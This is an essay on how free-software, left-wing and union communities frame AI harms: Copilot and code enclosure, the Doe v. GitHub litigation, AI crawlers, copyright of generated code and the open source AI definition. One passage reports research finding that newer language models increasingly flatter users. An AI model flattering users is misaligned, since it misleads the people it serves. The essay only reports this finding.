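# How anti-corporate open source communities frame AI harms and risks

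## Who these communities are and the terms they use

Free and open source software (FOSS) is software that anyone may run, study, change and share. Most of the internet's servers run on it, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies build their own products with it. Since 2021, many people who write FOSS, along with left-wing technology writers and labor organizers, have developed their own critique of AI. They blame the companies for unreliable output, taking shared work for private profit, badly paid labor and surveillance. Some of these critics also accept the better-known warning that AI might one day escape human control, some ignore it, and others regard it as a kind of advertising.

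### Three overlapping groups

A FOSS project is the set of people who look after one program. Many of the larger projects have a foundation, a nonprofit that holds the money and trademarks and pays for lawyers. FOSS communities now discuss AI at their gatherings. LWN, a news site that covers Linux, reported in its *Weekly Edition for February 12, 2026* (2026) on a keynote about war, scarcity and AI at FOSDEM, a yearly free software conference in Brussels.

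Left-wing writers on technology publish in blogs, newsletters and magazines, and they and their readers argue on forums that no single company owns. Mastodon works much like Twitter, except that independent operators each run a server with its own rules, and the servers exchange posts. Lemmy uses the same design for link-sharing forums like Reddit. *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) traces the appeal of decentralized networks partly to a wish to distribute power, and notes that Mastodon grew substantially after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022. People who joined for these reasons are unlikely to be neutral about large technology companies.

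These communities also include unions. Some organize programmers, some organize writers or office staff whose employers want to use AI, and a few have begun to organize data workers, the people who label, rate and filter the material that AI systems learn from. In tech-worker campaigns, employees protest against what their company builds or whom it sells to, often without a union contract.

These communities overlap. One person can maintain a program in the evening, post about it on Mastodon and pay union dues at work. The communities also share arguments. The developers of postmarketOS, a Linux system for phones, refuse AI-generated code, and one of the reasons in their rules is a complaint a union might make. *You can contribute if you* (2026), a study of such project rules, quotes it: companies build the models "in part with heavily exploited workers in unacceptable working conditions".

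"Anti-corporate" describes where these people put the blame, not hostility to business as such. *What is Free Software?*, the standard definition from the GNU Project, a long-running effort to write a free operating system, states that anyone may sell free software and that a program whose license forbids commercial use does not qualify as free. The project objects to proprietary programs, which the developer, not the user, controls. Left-wing writers and unions often go further and blame capitalism or the power of employers in general. Anti-corporate people can therefore disagree about whether a better-behaved company would solve the problem.

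FOSS could hardly afford a quarrel with all companies anyway, since their employees write so much of it. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, counted who wrote the 14,344 changes in one release of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Intel's employees wrote 11.1% of them. Employees of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, all of them large AI companies, together wrote about 16%. Developers with no employer wrote 3.9%, and Corbet could not place another 9.8%, so even if every unplaced developer were a volunteer, volunteers would account for less than 14%. (The kernel is an extreme case, because chip makers need it to run on their hardware. Plenty of small programs depend on one unpaid person.)

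### Software freedoms, copyleft and the commons

The GNU Project's definition consists of four freedoms, with numbers that start at zero because its authors realized late that they had left out the most basic one:

- Freedom 0: to run the program for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how it works and change it.
- Freedom 2: to pass on copies.
- Freedom 3: to pass on changed versions.

Freedoms 1 and 3 require access to the source code, the form of a program that people read and edit. Under freedom 0, only the user's purpose counts, so a programmer who detests AI companies cannot write a free license that bars them from running the program. Some developers now find this uncomfortable. The GNU Project also distinguishes "free software", a term about users' liberty, from "open source", which it regards as a different philosophy, though it concedes that nearly all open source programs are free.

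If an author puts a program in the public domain, a company can change it slightly and sell the result as a closed product, without giving buyers the freedom to copy or change it. Copyleft prevents this. The author keeps the copyright and lets everyone copy and change the program, on the condition that anyone who passes on a version passes on the same freedoms with it. The best-known copyleft license is the GNU General Public License, or GPL. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* describes what happens when a programmer wants to share an improvement that her employer would rather sell. Once the employer learns that the law allows distribution only as free software, it usually releases the improvement rather than throw it away. The condition applies only when someone passes the program on, so a company that changes a GPL program and uses it privately doesn't have to share the changes. The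 GNU Project has a separate license, the Affero GPL, for programs that people use over a network.

Many FOSS developers think of all free code as a commons, a resource that a community shares and governs by its own rules. Enclosure is the conversion of a commons into private property; the word comes from the fencing of shared farmland in England. Critics of AI apply it to the training of proprietary models on shared work, a charge that became prominent with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The comparison is imperfect because copying code, unlike fencing land, leaves the original available. Critics who use the term therefore have to explain what the community has lost, and they usually name credit, the duty to share improvements in return, and, over time, contributors.

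The scarce resource is the attention of maintainers, the people who review contributions to a project and decide what goes in. By Corbet's count, Charles Keepax reviewed 310 changes in a 70-day cycle, an average of more than four a day. Maintainers sign each change they accept from someone else, and five people supplied about a quarter of those signatures. Maintainers spend some of this time on newcomers in the hope that they will keep contributing, but of the 5,424 developers who first contributed between early 2019 and mid-2022, 36% never appeared in another release. *How Are Paid and Volunteer Open Source Developers Different?* (2024) cites earlier research in which volunteers faced up to 26 times as many rejections as employees. AI tools cut the time it takes to write a change far more than the time it takes to check one carefully. According to *You can contribute if you*, several projects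 that ban AI code argue that people learn to become maintainers by contributing.

### Language models, hallucination and catastrophic risk

The tools at issue are mostly large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. In pretraining, the developer repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing and code. In post-training, the developer adjusts them further, using worked examples and ratings by people or other programs, until the model follows instructions and completes tasks. Shared code is used in pretraining, while data workers contribute mostly to post-training. Neither stage guarantees that the model's output is true. A hallucination is fluent output that is false or refers to things that do not exist. *Why Language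 Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays as an example. No pattern connects a person to a date, so a model that has seen too little about someone cannot distinguish the right date from 364 wrong ones. The paper proves that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice the rate at which the same model, used as a judge, would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model that has just finished pretraining should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model scores better on average by guessing.

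Explanations of hallucination differ on where the fault lies. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, put much of it on how the field scores its models, which people could change. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents this explanation alongside a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Critics can cite the proof to blame the technology itself, but it offers little evidence of how often users encounter hallucinations. Some kinds have become much rarer. A Russian news report, Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026), says that Owen Queen of Stanford and a colleague tested 50 widely cited quirks of language models by running the original prompts on twenty models from 2024 to 2026. Nearly half the quirks had practically vanished, and the newest models almost never invented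 references. Three quirks had grown worse, including flattery of the user. Complaints about invented citations that were fair in 2023 are therefore a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes deaths or loss of human control on a very large scale, with human extinction as the extreme case. Many anti-corporate critics distrust the subject. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) explain that an executive who warns that a product could destroy civilization is also telling investors how powerful it is, and drawing attention away from harm that AI does now. Critics had coined terms for this suspicion well before, such as "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a company's inflated claims, and "stochastic parrot" for a model that strings words together without understanding them. This suspicion doesn't show that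 the warning is false, since a warning can be both useful to a company and true. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves note that some of the field's most revered researchers have issued it.

### Frames, and how groups join them

Sociologists who study protest use the term "frame" for a shared account of what is wrong, who is to blame, what should be done and why people should act. In *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, a review of the research, Benford and Snow (2000) divide building a frame into three tasks. Diagnosis is identifying a problem and who is to blame for it, prognosis is proposing a solution and a plan for achieving it, and motivation is calling people to act.

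People who agree on a problem often disagree about its cause. Benford found this in the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, whose members all feared the bomb but quarreled over whether to blame runaway technology, the defense industry, capitalism, moral decline or one of the superpowers. What people blame limits which remedies seem reasonable. Calls to action can also backfire. The more those activists stressed how severe and urgent the threat was, the less they felt able to do anything about it, and they fell back on the language of duty.

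Three people might object to an AI coding tool that writes programs and can run commands on its own. A copyleft lawyer sees it reproduce part of a GPL program without the license. She blames the company that trained it and wants the company to honor the license or, better, publish the model so that anyone can study and change it. A union organizer at a firm that has bought the tool hardly cares about licenses. The organizer blames management for raising everyone's targets and no longer hiring juniors, and wants a clause in the next contract. A third person worries about loss of control because the tool acts with less supervision every few months and its makers use it to build its successor. This person blames a race between companies, or perhaps an unsolved technical problem, and wants outside testing before release and a halt if the tests go badly.

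Benford and Snow call it frame bridging when activists link compatible grievances that were previously unconnected. West German campaigners against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund did this with peace, ecology, women's and labor groups. The lawyer, the organizer and the worried person could do the same by supporting, each for a different reason, a law that makes the company disclose how it trained and tested the tool. They would disagree about the remedy the lawyer prefers, which is for the company to publish the model's weights. The lawyer sees this as freedom, but the worried person sees it as losing the last means of control, because nobody can recall the copies once the weights are published.

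Disputes can be compared by asking what harm people name, whom they blame, what remedy they seek, and whether they accept, ignore or reject catastrophic risk. The last question is not part of Benford and Snow's scheme, but alliances over AI laws depend on it. The question about harm needs care because "AI" may mean a method, a single model, a chatbot, a data center or a machine that does not exist yet. Luccioni and LaCroix complain that protesters switch between these meanings and, by treating AI as one autonomous thing, end up repeating the companies' own publicity. In Benford and Snow's account, a claim persuades when its audience can point to something in the world that looks like proof, so a frame's success does not show that it is accurate.

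### What the evidence can show

Researchers can count votes, contracts and written policies and check what each one requires. But a handful of maintainers may have written a project's AI policy, and it may not match what most contributors think. Inferring views from what a policy omits is even harder, because a policy about code review, for example, has no reason to mention human extinction. The people who wrote it may reject that risk, fear it or never have thought about it.

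Forum posts are weaker evidence. When a Lemmy commenter writes that most models break the licenses of their training data, it shows that the charge circulates there, but not how many readers agree. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that anti-AI communities on Reddit have grown quickly and have spread terms such as "AI slop", for low-quality generated material, and "clanker", an insult for AI systems. But people join those communities to oppose AI, so their anger can't be taken as the opinion of programmers or of the left.

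When researchers question members of these communities more closely, they tend to find milder and more specific views. In early 2026 Bluesky, another decentralized network, released an LLM tool for building custom feeds. It soon became the second-most-blocked account on the site, which news coverage attributed to an anti-AI user base. Mahinpei and colleagues interviewed 20 volunteers from Bluesky and Mastodon about seven possible uses of generative AI, from correcting a post's grammar to curating a feed. Hardly anyone was simply for or against it. Participants would accept one use and refuse another, depending on the technology, how the network introduced it, and what it was for. The study cannot show how common such mixed views are, because its sample was small and most of the volunteers had some technical experience on these networks.

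## GitHub Copilot and the charge that AI encloses shared code

In June 2021 GitHub, the largest host of open source code, released a trial version of Copilot, a tool that suggests the next lines of a program as the programmer types. Microsoft owns GitHub and is a major investor in OpenAI, which supplied Codex, the language model behind the tool. Codex was trained on billions of lines of public code, much of it licensed on conditions such as crediting the author or, under the GPL, passing on the same freedoms. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, said that Copilot's output belonged to its user and that training on public data was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. If he was right, the license conditions did not apply to Copilot's use of the code.

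### The questions GitHub would not answer

The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American nonprofit that supports FOSS projects and enforces copyleft licenses, privately asked Microsoft and GitHub for the legal basis of Friedman's statement, but they offered none. The Conservancy's policy fellow, Kühn (2022), then raised the issue publicly in *If Software is My Copilot, Who Programmed My Software?*, pointing out that GitHub would not name the projects it had trained Copilot on but had admitted that the system encountered the text of the GPL more than 700,000 times. The training set therefore almost certainly included copylefted code.

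Kühn considered whether Copilot's use of shared code was fair use. The nearest American precedent he could find was the Authors Guild's suit against Google for scanning whole books. Google won because it used the scans for a search engine that showed readers short snippets, which did not replace the books. Kühn argued that the equivalent for code would be a search tool that led a programmer to a project that had already solved her problem, so that she could use its code under its license. Copilot instead gave her the code without directing her to the project. Kühn also stressed that fair use is a defense the company has to prove, and he saw no reason to argue the point for Microsoft in advance.

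Kühn did not object to the technology itself. He imagined a world in which anyone could reproduce and retrain every model, with the training data, the models and the code they wrote all under copyleft. He concluded that policy would decide whether AI helped or harmed software freedom, and he blamed Microsoft and GitHub for the policy they had chosen. The essay doesn't discuss machines escaping control. Kühn expected AI, which he called "usually slow-moving", to cause little upheaval, and he dismissed talk of the end of free software as more of the field's habitual overoptimism. That forecast has held up poorly. In *Facing LLM-gen-AI in FOSS* (2026), Software Freedom Conservancy conceded that bans alone were no longer a good strategy. Kühn's legal argument doesn't depend on the forecast, though.

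GitHub began selling Copilot in June 2022. A week later, *Give Up GitHub* (Kühn and Gingerich 2022) called on all FOSS developers to leave the site. The Conservancy ended its own use of GitHub and stopped accepting new member projects that had no long-term plan to leave, though it did not force out existing members. *Give Up GitHub* listed three questions that GitHub had promised for a year to answer and then refused to discuss: what case law supported Friedman's position, which projects and licenses were in the training set, and why Microsoft had trained Copilot on FOSS but not on the code of Windows and Office.

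The question of why Copilot was trained on FOSS but not on Windows code is awkward for Microsoft. The company could answer that Windows code is a trade secret, whereas FOSS is public. But its representatives had told the Conservancy that the model contained no copies of the software it learned from, and if that were strictly true, training on Windows would not reveal any of its code. A cautious company might still sensibly exclude its secrets because it cannot undo even a rare leak, but giving that reason would amount to admitting that leaks happen.

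Many developers disagreed with the Conservancy. WP Tavern's *Software Freedom Conservancy Calls for GitHub Boycott* reports a common view that Copilot had only read and learned from the code, which anyone may do. On LWN, a reader asked whether free software supporters wanted to stop people from building models, including free ones, from public data, and called this copyright maximalism. Wol (2022), in *Why is Copilot so bad?*, replied that the model was fine and the problem was how people used its output, which had to be a derivative of the input code.

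Kühn had embraced the word "maximalist" with some embarrassment. Free software activists mostly dislike strong copyright, but they use it because a license can only impose conditions on acts that copyright controls. They call this a "judo move", in which the weaker party uses the opponent's force. Kühn reasoned that companies would exploit any limit on copyleft that FOSS projects accepted voluntarily, while claiming every right they could for their own products. He therefore wanted copyleft to reach as far as copyright does until a court ruled otherwise.

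### Doe v. GitHub

In November 2022 the programmer and lawyer Matthew Butterick and a class-action law firm sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI on behalf of possibly millions of GitHub users. Butterick (2022), in *We've filed a lawsuit challenging GitHub Copilot*, accused the companies of "unprecedented open-source software piracy". The Software Freedom Conservancy did not join in. Its statement the next day, *On the filing of the Class Action Law Suit over GitHub's Copilot* (2022), called the problem dire but asked for careful, community-oriented deliberation. Others in open source opposed the suit outright. For example, *The GitHub Copilot Lawsuit Threatens Open Source and Human Progress*, published on boxofcables.dev, argued that a victory for the plaintiffs would do free software more damage than Copilot had.

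Authors who sue AI companies usually claim that the companies copied their work without permission. That claim is weaker for programmers who have given anyone permission to copy their code, as Skadden's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* (2024) explains. Butterick's clients relied mainly on two other claims. One was under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing copyright notices, authors' names and license terms from a work. The other was breach of contract, because the licenses required users to keep that information.

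Judge Jon Tigar of the federal court for the Northern District of California narrowed the case in stages. In his *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024), he permanently dismissed the DMCA claim because the programmers had not shown Copilot producing an identical copy of their work. They had pointed to a Copilot setting that blocks suggestions of about 150 characters or more if they match public code, and argued that nobody would build such a filter unless the tool copied. Tigar replied that the filter did not make it more likely that Copilot would copy *their* code. The programmers also cited research by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who found that models repeat more of their training data as they grow. But the same researchers found that Copilot rarely did so in ordinary use, and mostly when given a long excerpt very similar to the original.

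OpenAI had argued that ignoring the credit requirements could not break a contract because they were conditions of the copyright permission, not promises. Tigar let the contract claim go ahead anyway.

The programmers appealed on the DMCA and lost in the Ninth Circuit on September 16, 2026 (*Doe v. GitHub, Inc*). The judges accepted that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of harm to sue, but decided the case on the DMCA's words "remove or alter". By the programmers' own account, Copilot writes new code that never carried a notice, so there is no notice for it to remove. The judges would not consider a second theory, about what happens to notices when code is used for training, because the programmers had forfeited it earlier in the case.

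The ruling leaves AI companies with some legal risk. *Doe v. Github* (2026), written for CCIA, a trade association that had filed a brief supporting the companies, acknowledges that AI-generated code can still infringe copyright and that close similarity can still count as evidence that someone removed a copyright notice. Two contract claims also remain, one against all the defendants and one against GitHub alone for selling licensed material. The first concerns eleven licenses that GitHub suggests to its users, which all require credit, a copyright notice and a copy of the terms. Winning that claim could bring the programmers damages but would not by itself oblige Microsoft to publish a model.

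The suit also cannot settle whether training on GPL code is fair use, because it no longer contains a claim raising that question. Other cases do raise it, and judges have disagreed. Thirteen novelists and other writers who lost to Meta on fair use want to appeal, arguing in part that rulings already conflict, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. In October 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against a defunct legal research startup. The judges specified that the case did not involve generative AI, but lawyers expect disputes over the ruling's reach to begin almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

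### What a company can enclose if the code is still there

Critics who call this enclosure say it happens in stages. Programmers publish code so that others can use and improve it. A company gathers the code, trains a model on it, keeps the model secret and sells access to it. People who use the model then receive code without the authors' names or the license terms, and can put it into closed products. *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering* (sircmpwn, 2022) calls this stage "open source laundering"; sircmpwn disclosed that his company competes with GitHub. Over time, the commons loses contributors, because a programmer who gets a working function from a chatbot never visits the project it came from, and so doesn't report its bugs or become a maintainer.

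Nobody disputes the first two steps. When a model repeats someone's code, the license terms are lost, but models do this less often than the word "laundering" suggests. The plaintiffs in Doe v. GitHub conceded that Copilot more often produces a modified version than an exact copy. A person who learns a technique from a GPL program can use it in closed software without owing the author anything, so critics need to show that the model takes more than technique.

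Evidence for the loss of contributors comes mostly from related communities. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, with similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about a quarter relative to those sites. People may stop asking questions in public more readily than they stop contributing code, so the finding makes the fourth step plausible but does not establish it.

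The serious objection to the enclosure argument is that FOSS developers still have their code, unlike villagers shut out of a fenced pasture. After OpenAI trains on a GPL program, the license still binds everyone who passes the program on. Some copyleft supporters partly agree. In *Why is Copilot so bad?*, LtWorf (2022) wrote that if all source code were in the public domain, everyone would welcome Copilot's help. LtWorf's complaint was that copyright still exists and in practice binds some people more than others.

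pabs (2022), in *Why is Copilot so bad?*, went further and denied that abolishing copyright would make software free. Free software depends on equal access between the people who write a program and the people who receive it, and companies can keep source code secret without any help from copyright. I think this is the best reply to the pasture objection, because it shifts attention from the old code to whatever people make with it.

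A company can still withhold its model, its training records, and the improvements its own programmers make with the model's help. Copyleft pressures employers to release an improvement rather than throw it away, but a company with a good coding model can escape that pressure by generating a substitute for the free program and keeping everything. "Enclosure" therefore describes what may happen to future contributions fairly well, though it is a poor description of what happens to existing code.

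### Crawlers and the cost of handing out copies

One part of the software commons, the servers that host it, can be overused like a shared pasture. A server can answer only so many requests at once, and somebody pays for the bandwidth. AI companies collect training data with crawlers, programs that download page after page, and a code-hosting site has an enormous number of pages because it generates one for every past version of every file.

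Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for open source projects, reported in *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024) that one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in a month, costing the site more than $5,000 in bandwidth. When Read the Docs blocked AI crawlers, its daily traffic for downloaded files fell from about 800 gigabytes to 200, saving roughly $1,500 a month. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025) that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic. Readers tend to want the same popular pages, which the foundation can serve from nearby copies using fewer resources, while crawlers also fetch obscure pages. Not every bot belongs to an AI company, so the Wikimedia figures are an upper limit on AI's share.

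Site owners traditionally post a file, robots.txt, that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone, but it works only if the crawler's operator obeys it. Operators can also spread their requests over thousands of internet addresses, which makes blocking by address nearly useless. In January 2025 the programmer Xe Iaso wrote Anubis, a free program that stands in front of a website and gives each visiting browser a small puzzle. The browser must try numbers until one of them, combined with a text from the server, produces a result that starts with enough zeros. A person's computer does this once, in a moment, while a crawler that keeps changing its identity has to do it repeatedly.

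GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, put Anubis in front of its code server. Anubis makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle before it can load a page. Over two and a half hours, only about 3% of some 81,000 requests got past the puzzle. The other 97% can't all have been AI crawlers, since Anubis also blocks people who have turned off JavaScript, which the puzzle requires. A company that trains models has the computing power to solve many puzzles, and in August 2025 Codeberg, a nonprofit alternative to GitHub, reported that crawlers had started solving them.

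### Code that nobody owns

Copyleft's problem with AI extends beyond training to the code that models write. FOSS projects now receive such code, and some ban it partly because of doubts about copyright. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for software freedom, examined those doubts in *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026).

Copyright arises automatically when a person writes something, and only the copyright owner can license the work. Code that nobody owns is in the public domain, so nobody can set terms for it, including copyleft terms.

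Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. FSFE's example is that nobody can own the idea of lions loosely performing *Hamlet*, but *The Lion King* is protected. A person who asks a model for a program may contribute only the idea, while the model supplies the expression. In 1965 the US Copyright Office asked whether a human or a machine had conceived and executed the creative elements of a work, and it reaffirmed that approach in January 2025. Most EU governments took a similar view when the Council of the EU asked them in 2024. On this view, code that comes entirely from a model has no copyright, but a person who contributes enough creative work may own all or part of the result. FSFE considers prompts alone insufficient and lists the UK and Ireland as outliers.

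A GPL project that accepts a few generated functions keeps its copyright in everything its human contributors wrote. But as the generated share grows, a company can take more of the code and make it proprietary. The company's own generated code has no stronger legal protection, but the company never publishes it, which is pabs's point about secret source code. Losing copyright therefore harms the company far less than it harms a project that publishes its code.

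The dispute over chardet, a Python library that guesses which character encoding a text uses, shows how quickly this can become practical. Mark Pilgrim originally released chardet under the LGPL, a less restrictive variant of the GPL, and Dan Blanchard later took over as maintainer. In March 2026 Blanchard released version 7.0, a rewrite produced with Anthropic's Claude, under the MIT license, which lets anyone use the code in closed products. Pilgrim reappeared on the project's GitHub page to object that the maintainers had no right to change the license. He argued that because they knew the old code well, this was not a clean-room rewrite, in which one team describes what a program does and a second team, which has never seen the code, writes a new one.

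Blanchard agreed that the rewrite was not done in a traditional clean room. But he had started Claude in an empty directory and told it not to use LGPL code, and a plagiarism detector for software found less than 1.3% similarity between the new version and any earlier one. That is decent evidence that the rewrite did not copy Pilgrim's expression. It doesn't show that the rewrite was independent of the earlier code, since chardet was very probably in Claude's training data.

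If the new version derives from the old one, the LGPL still applies and Pilgrim is right. If it doesn't, and Claude wrote nearly all of it, then under FSFE's analysis Blanchard may own too little of the code to put it under the MIT license or any other. The code might then be in the public domain, which wouldn't help Pilgrim, because public domain code has no copyleft either.

Copyleft never prevented anyone from rewriting a program. The GNU Project itself began by writing free replacements for the programs of Unix, a proprietary operating system. But rewriting used to take so much labor that most companies found it cheaper to comply with the license, and copyleft depended on that. AI reduces that labor. A maintainer of chardet used it to rewrite the program and move it away from copyleft, and a company could do the same to a library it would rather not share.

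### Forbid training, free the models, or leave copyright alone

The most direct remedy is a license that forbids AI training, but such a license conflicts with the definition of free software. In *Is it free software?*, a comment on LWN, NYKevin (2026) gave the example of a programmer who trains a small model on one project, on her own computer, and shares the output under the project's own license. A blanket ban would stop her, which would violate freedom 1, to study and change the program, and freedom 3, to pass on changed versions. Another reader, rgmoore, added that training is a way of studying code, and that forbidding one way of studying it is like forbidding one kind of user. The GPL also doesn't allow people to add their own restrictions, so a developer could not attach the ban to a program that includes other people's GPL code.

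Rgmoore proposed judging each case by whether a human who did the same thing would infringe copyright. A reader called draco objected that a human can choose to obey copyright law and a language model can't. The discussion then drifted to whether deleting a truly intelligent machine would amount to killing it. One commenter compared deleting a model to scrubbing mildew off a shower. NYKevin had already set aside the subject of human-level AI, and commenters barely discussed whether such a machine might be dangerous.

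In *Histomat of F/OSS*, the free software developer Hong Minhee writes that he wants models to learn from his code, but rejects training that produces "proprietary models that become the exclusive property of AI corporations". He would extend licenses so that the results of training stay in the commons, much as the Affero GPL extended copyleft to programs that people use over a network. The technologist Ben Werdmuller, who quotes Hong with approval, adds that authors should also have a say before anyone trains on their work. He points to Apertus, a fully open model from the Swiss university ETH, as a sign that a different arrangement is possible.

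This proposal fits the four freedoms much better than a ban, and it addresses the enclosure complaint directly because it targets the model rather than the code. But it would be hard to enforce. Developers would first have to find out whose code a company had used, information GitHub refused to give the Conservancy. A model trained on millions of projects would also fall under many licenses at once, some of them incompatible.

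The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that has long sided with programmers against large copyright owners, opposes any attempt to solve this by strengthening copyright. It filed a brief against the programmers' DMCA theory in Doe v. GitHub. When the programmers lost, *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) called the ruling a big win for internet users and programmers. EFF was on the same side as Microsoft and CCIA, but for its own reasons. *EFF to Courts* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) argues that stricter rules would lock in existing gatekeepers and the profits of massive rightsholders while helping neither the public nor individual artists. It adds that film studios once fought the video recorder in similar terms. *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone* (McSherry and Noble, 2026) lists researchers, journalists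 and people with disabilities among those who depend on fair use, none of whom is a party to these lawsuits.

Stricter copyright might also entrench the big AI companies. In the New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft, the US Department of Justice argued that if training required paid licenses, perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford them. Walled Culture's *US government argues that fair use applies to OpenAI's training of LLMs* (2026) notes that the department is a surprising ally for EFF, especially as it also appealed to national security and the use of AI in weapons. The argument about cost holds up without those appeals, since a university team building the next Apertus would face the same fees as OpenAI with a fraction of the money. On LWN, a reader called farnz expected AI companies to pay off Disney and its peers, and small authors to get nothing.

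EFF's position creates a problem for copyleft supporters. They mostly want reciprocity, not fees, and they can demand it only where the law requires permission. If training is fair use, a company needs no license to train, so it can ignore Hong's conditions just as it could ignore a ban. NYKevin saw one way around this, which is to make people agree to a contract before they can see the code. FOSS developers have historically avoided such contracts, and a project that adopted one would have to restrict access to code it had published for everyone.

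## The dispute over what counts as open source AI

Developers who want the models trained on their code to be free first have to decide what a free model must include. An ordinary free program must include its source code, but a model has no exact equivalent, and the organizations that define "free software" and "open source" disagree about whether the training data must be included. The label has also had legal consequences since 2024, because the EU exempts open source models from part of its AI law.

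### What a user needs to study and change a model

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is the American nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software. Its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) divides a model into its weights, the code that prepared the data and ran the training, and the training data. A person who has only the weights can run the model on her own hardware without going through a company. She can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on her own examples. But if it gives a strange answer, she can't check the data it was trained on.

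Meta published the weights of its Llama models under its own license but routinely did not disclose how its engineers had chosen the training data, according to Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data*. Ai2, a Seattle nonprofit, releases all the components of its Olmo models.

| Part | What a user can do with it | Llama | Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model and fine-tune it | Published, with restrictions | Published under a free license |
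| Training code | See how the developer trained it, and repeat the procedure | Withheld | Published |
| Training data | Check the sources, remove some, retrain | Withheld | Published |

One group of researchers studied how models remember by inserting new information into Olmo's training data and tracking how the model memorized or forgot it. They needed the full dataset and copies of the model saved partway through training, neither of which Meta released for Llama.

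### The definition of October 2024

Meta called Llama open source, and critics call this openwashing, which means advertising a product as open while withholding what people need to study or change it. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) wanted a standard for judging such claims, and in October 2024 it published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition.

The definition applies the four software freedoms to AI systems. To exercise them, people need what the Open Source Initiative calls the preferred form for making modifications, which for software is the source code. For a model, the developer has to publish the weights, the complete code for training and running it, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system".

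The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* does not always require developers to publish their training data. If anyone may legally share the data, the developer must share it. If it is on the public web or for sale, the developer must list where to get it. If nobody may pass it on, as with patient records, the developer must describe it precisely enough for another hospital to assemble a matching set from its own patients.

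Privacy is one reason for this leniency, since a rule requiring developers to release all training data would exclude most medical AI. Copyright is another, because EU law lets developers copy protected works for training but not redistribute them, according to an article on All Things Open. A developer could therefore train a model legally and then break the law by publishing the dataset. Pythia, one of the most open models of 2023, was trained on a public collection that included nearly 200,000 pirated books, which a Danish anti-piracy group had taken down.

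The OSI's third reason is feasibility. It expects open source models to occupy a tiny niche if they can be trained only on data that everyone may share, while proprietary models are trained on everything. The OSI also denies that training data is a model's source code. People who modify a finished model usually start from the weights, and the volunteers who helped with the drafting rated the training and data-processing code as more important for modifying a model than the data.

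### Objections from the free software side

Richard Stallman, who started the GNU Project and the Free Software Foundation (FSF), had addressed part of the question in August 2023. Someone on the mailing list for the text editor Emacs asked whether models are "just data" or more like compiled programs. Stallman answered that the classification wasn't crucial, because models are certainly "part of the control over the system's behavior" and so ought to have a free license. None of the models he had heard of had one. Companies either kept them secret on a server or restricted what people could use them for. His argument follows from the purpose of free software, which is to let users control their computing, but it covers only the weights.

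The Free Software Foundation (FSF) later extended the demand to training data. According to its *Free Software Supporter* (2024), a machine learning application is free only if its training data and related scripts also respect the four freedoms. In slides for a February 2025 FOSDEM talk, the FSF specified that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch, not only add to its training. In March 2026 it learned that Anthropic had apparently trained on a book whose copyright the FSF holds. It urged the company to give every user the complete training inputs, model, settings and code, according to Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*.

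The FSF accepts that a developer may have a good moral reason to withhold patient records. According to the statement that FOSS Force quotes, it would still call the resulting model nonfree, though it might excuse people who use it for something as vital as diagnosing disease. So the OSI and the FSF would both let a hospital run the model and keep its records private. They disagree about what to call the model because the OSI wants "open source" to cover the best that a law-abiding developer can do, while the FSF wants "free" to describe what the user receives.

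The Software Freedom Conservancy objected mainly to the OSI's haste. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, wrote that people had discussed free software for decades before anyone issued the official definition of open source. The OSI's work on AI, by contrast, was recent and had begun with Microsoft's GitHub as a "Thought Leader". Nobody had consulted the novelists, painters and musicians whose work was in the training sets. Kühn said he didn't know whether only freely licensed data would respect users' rights, and he expected the best minds to need at least a decade to find out. He wanted the OSI to reissue its text as recommendations, and announced that he would run for its board to make that happen.

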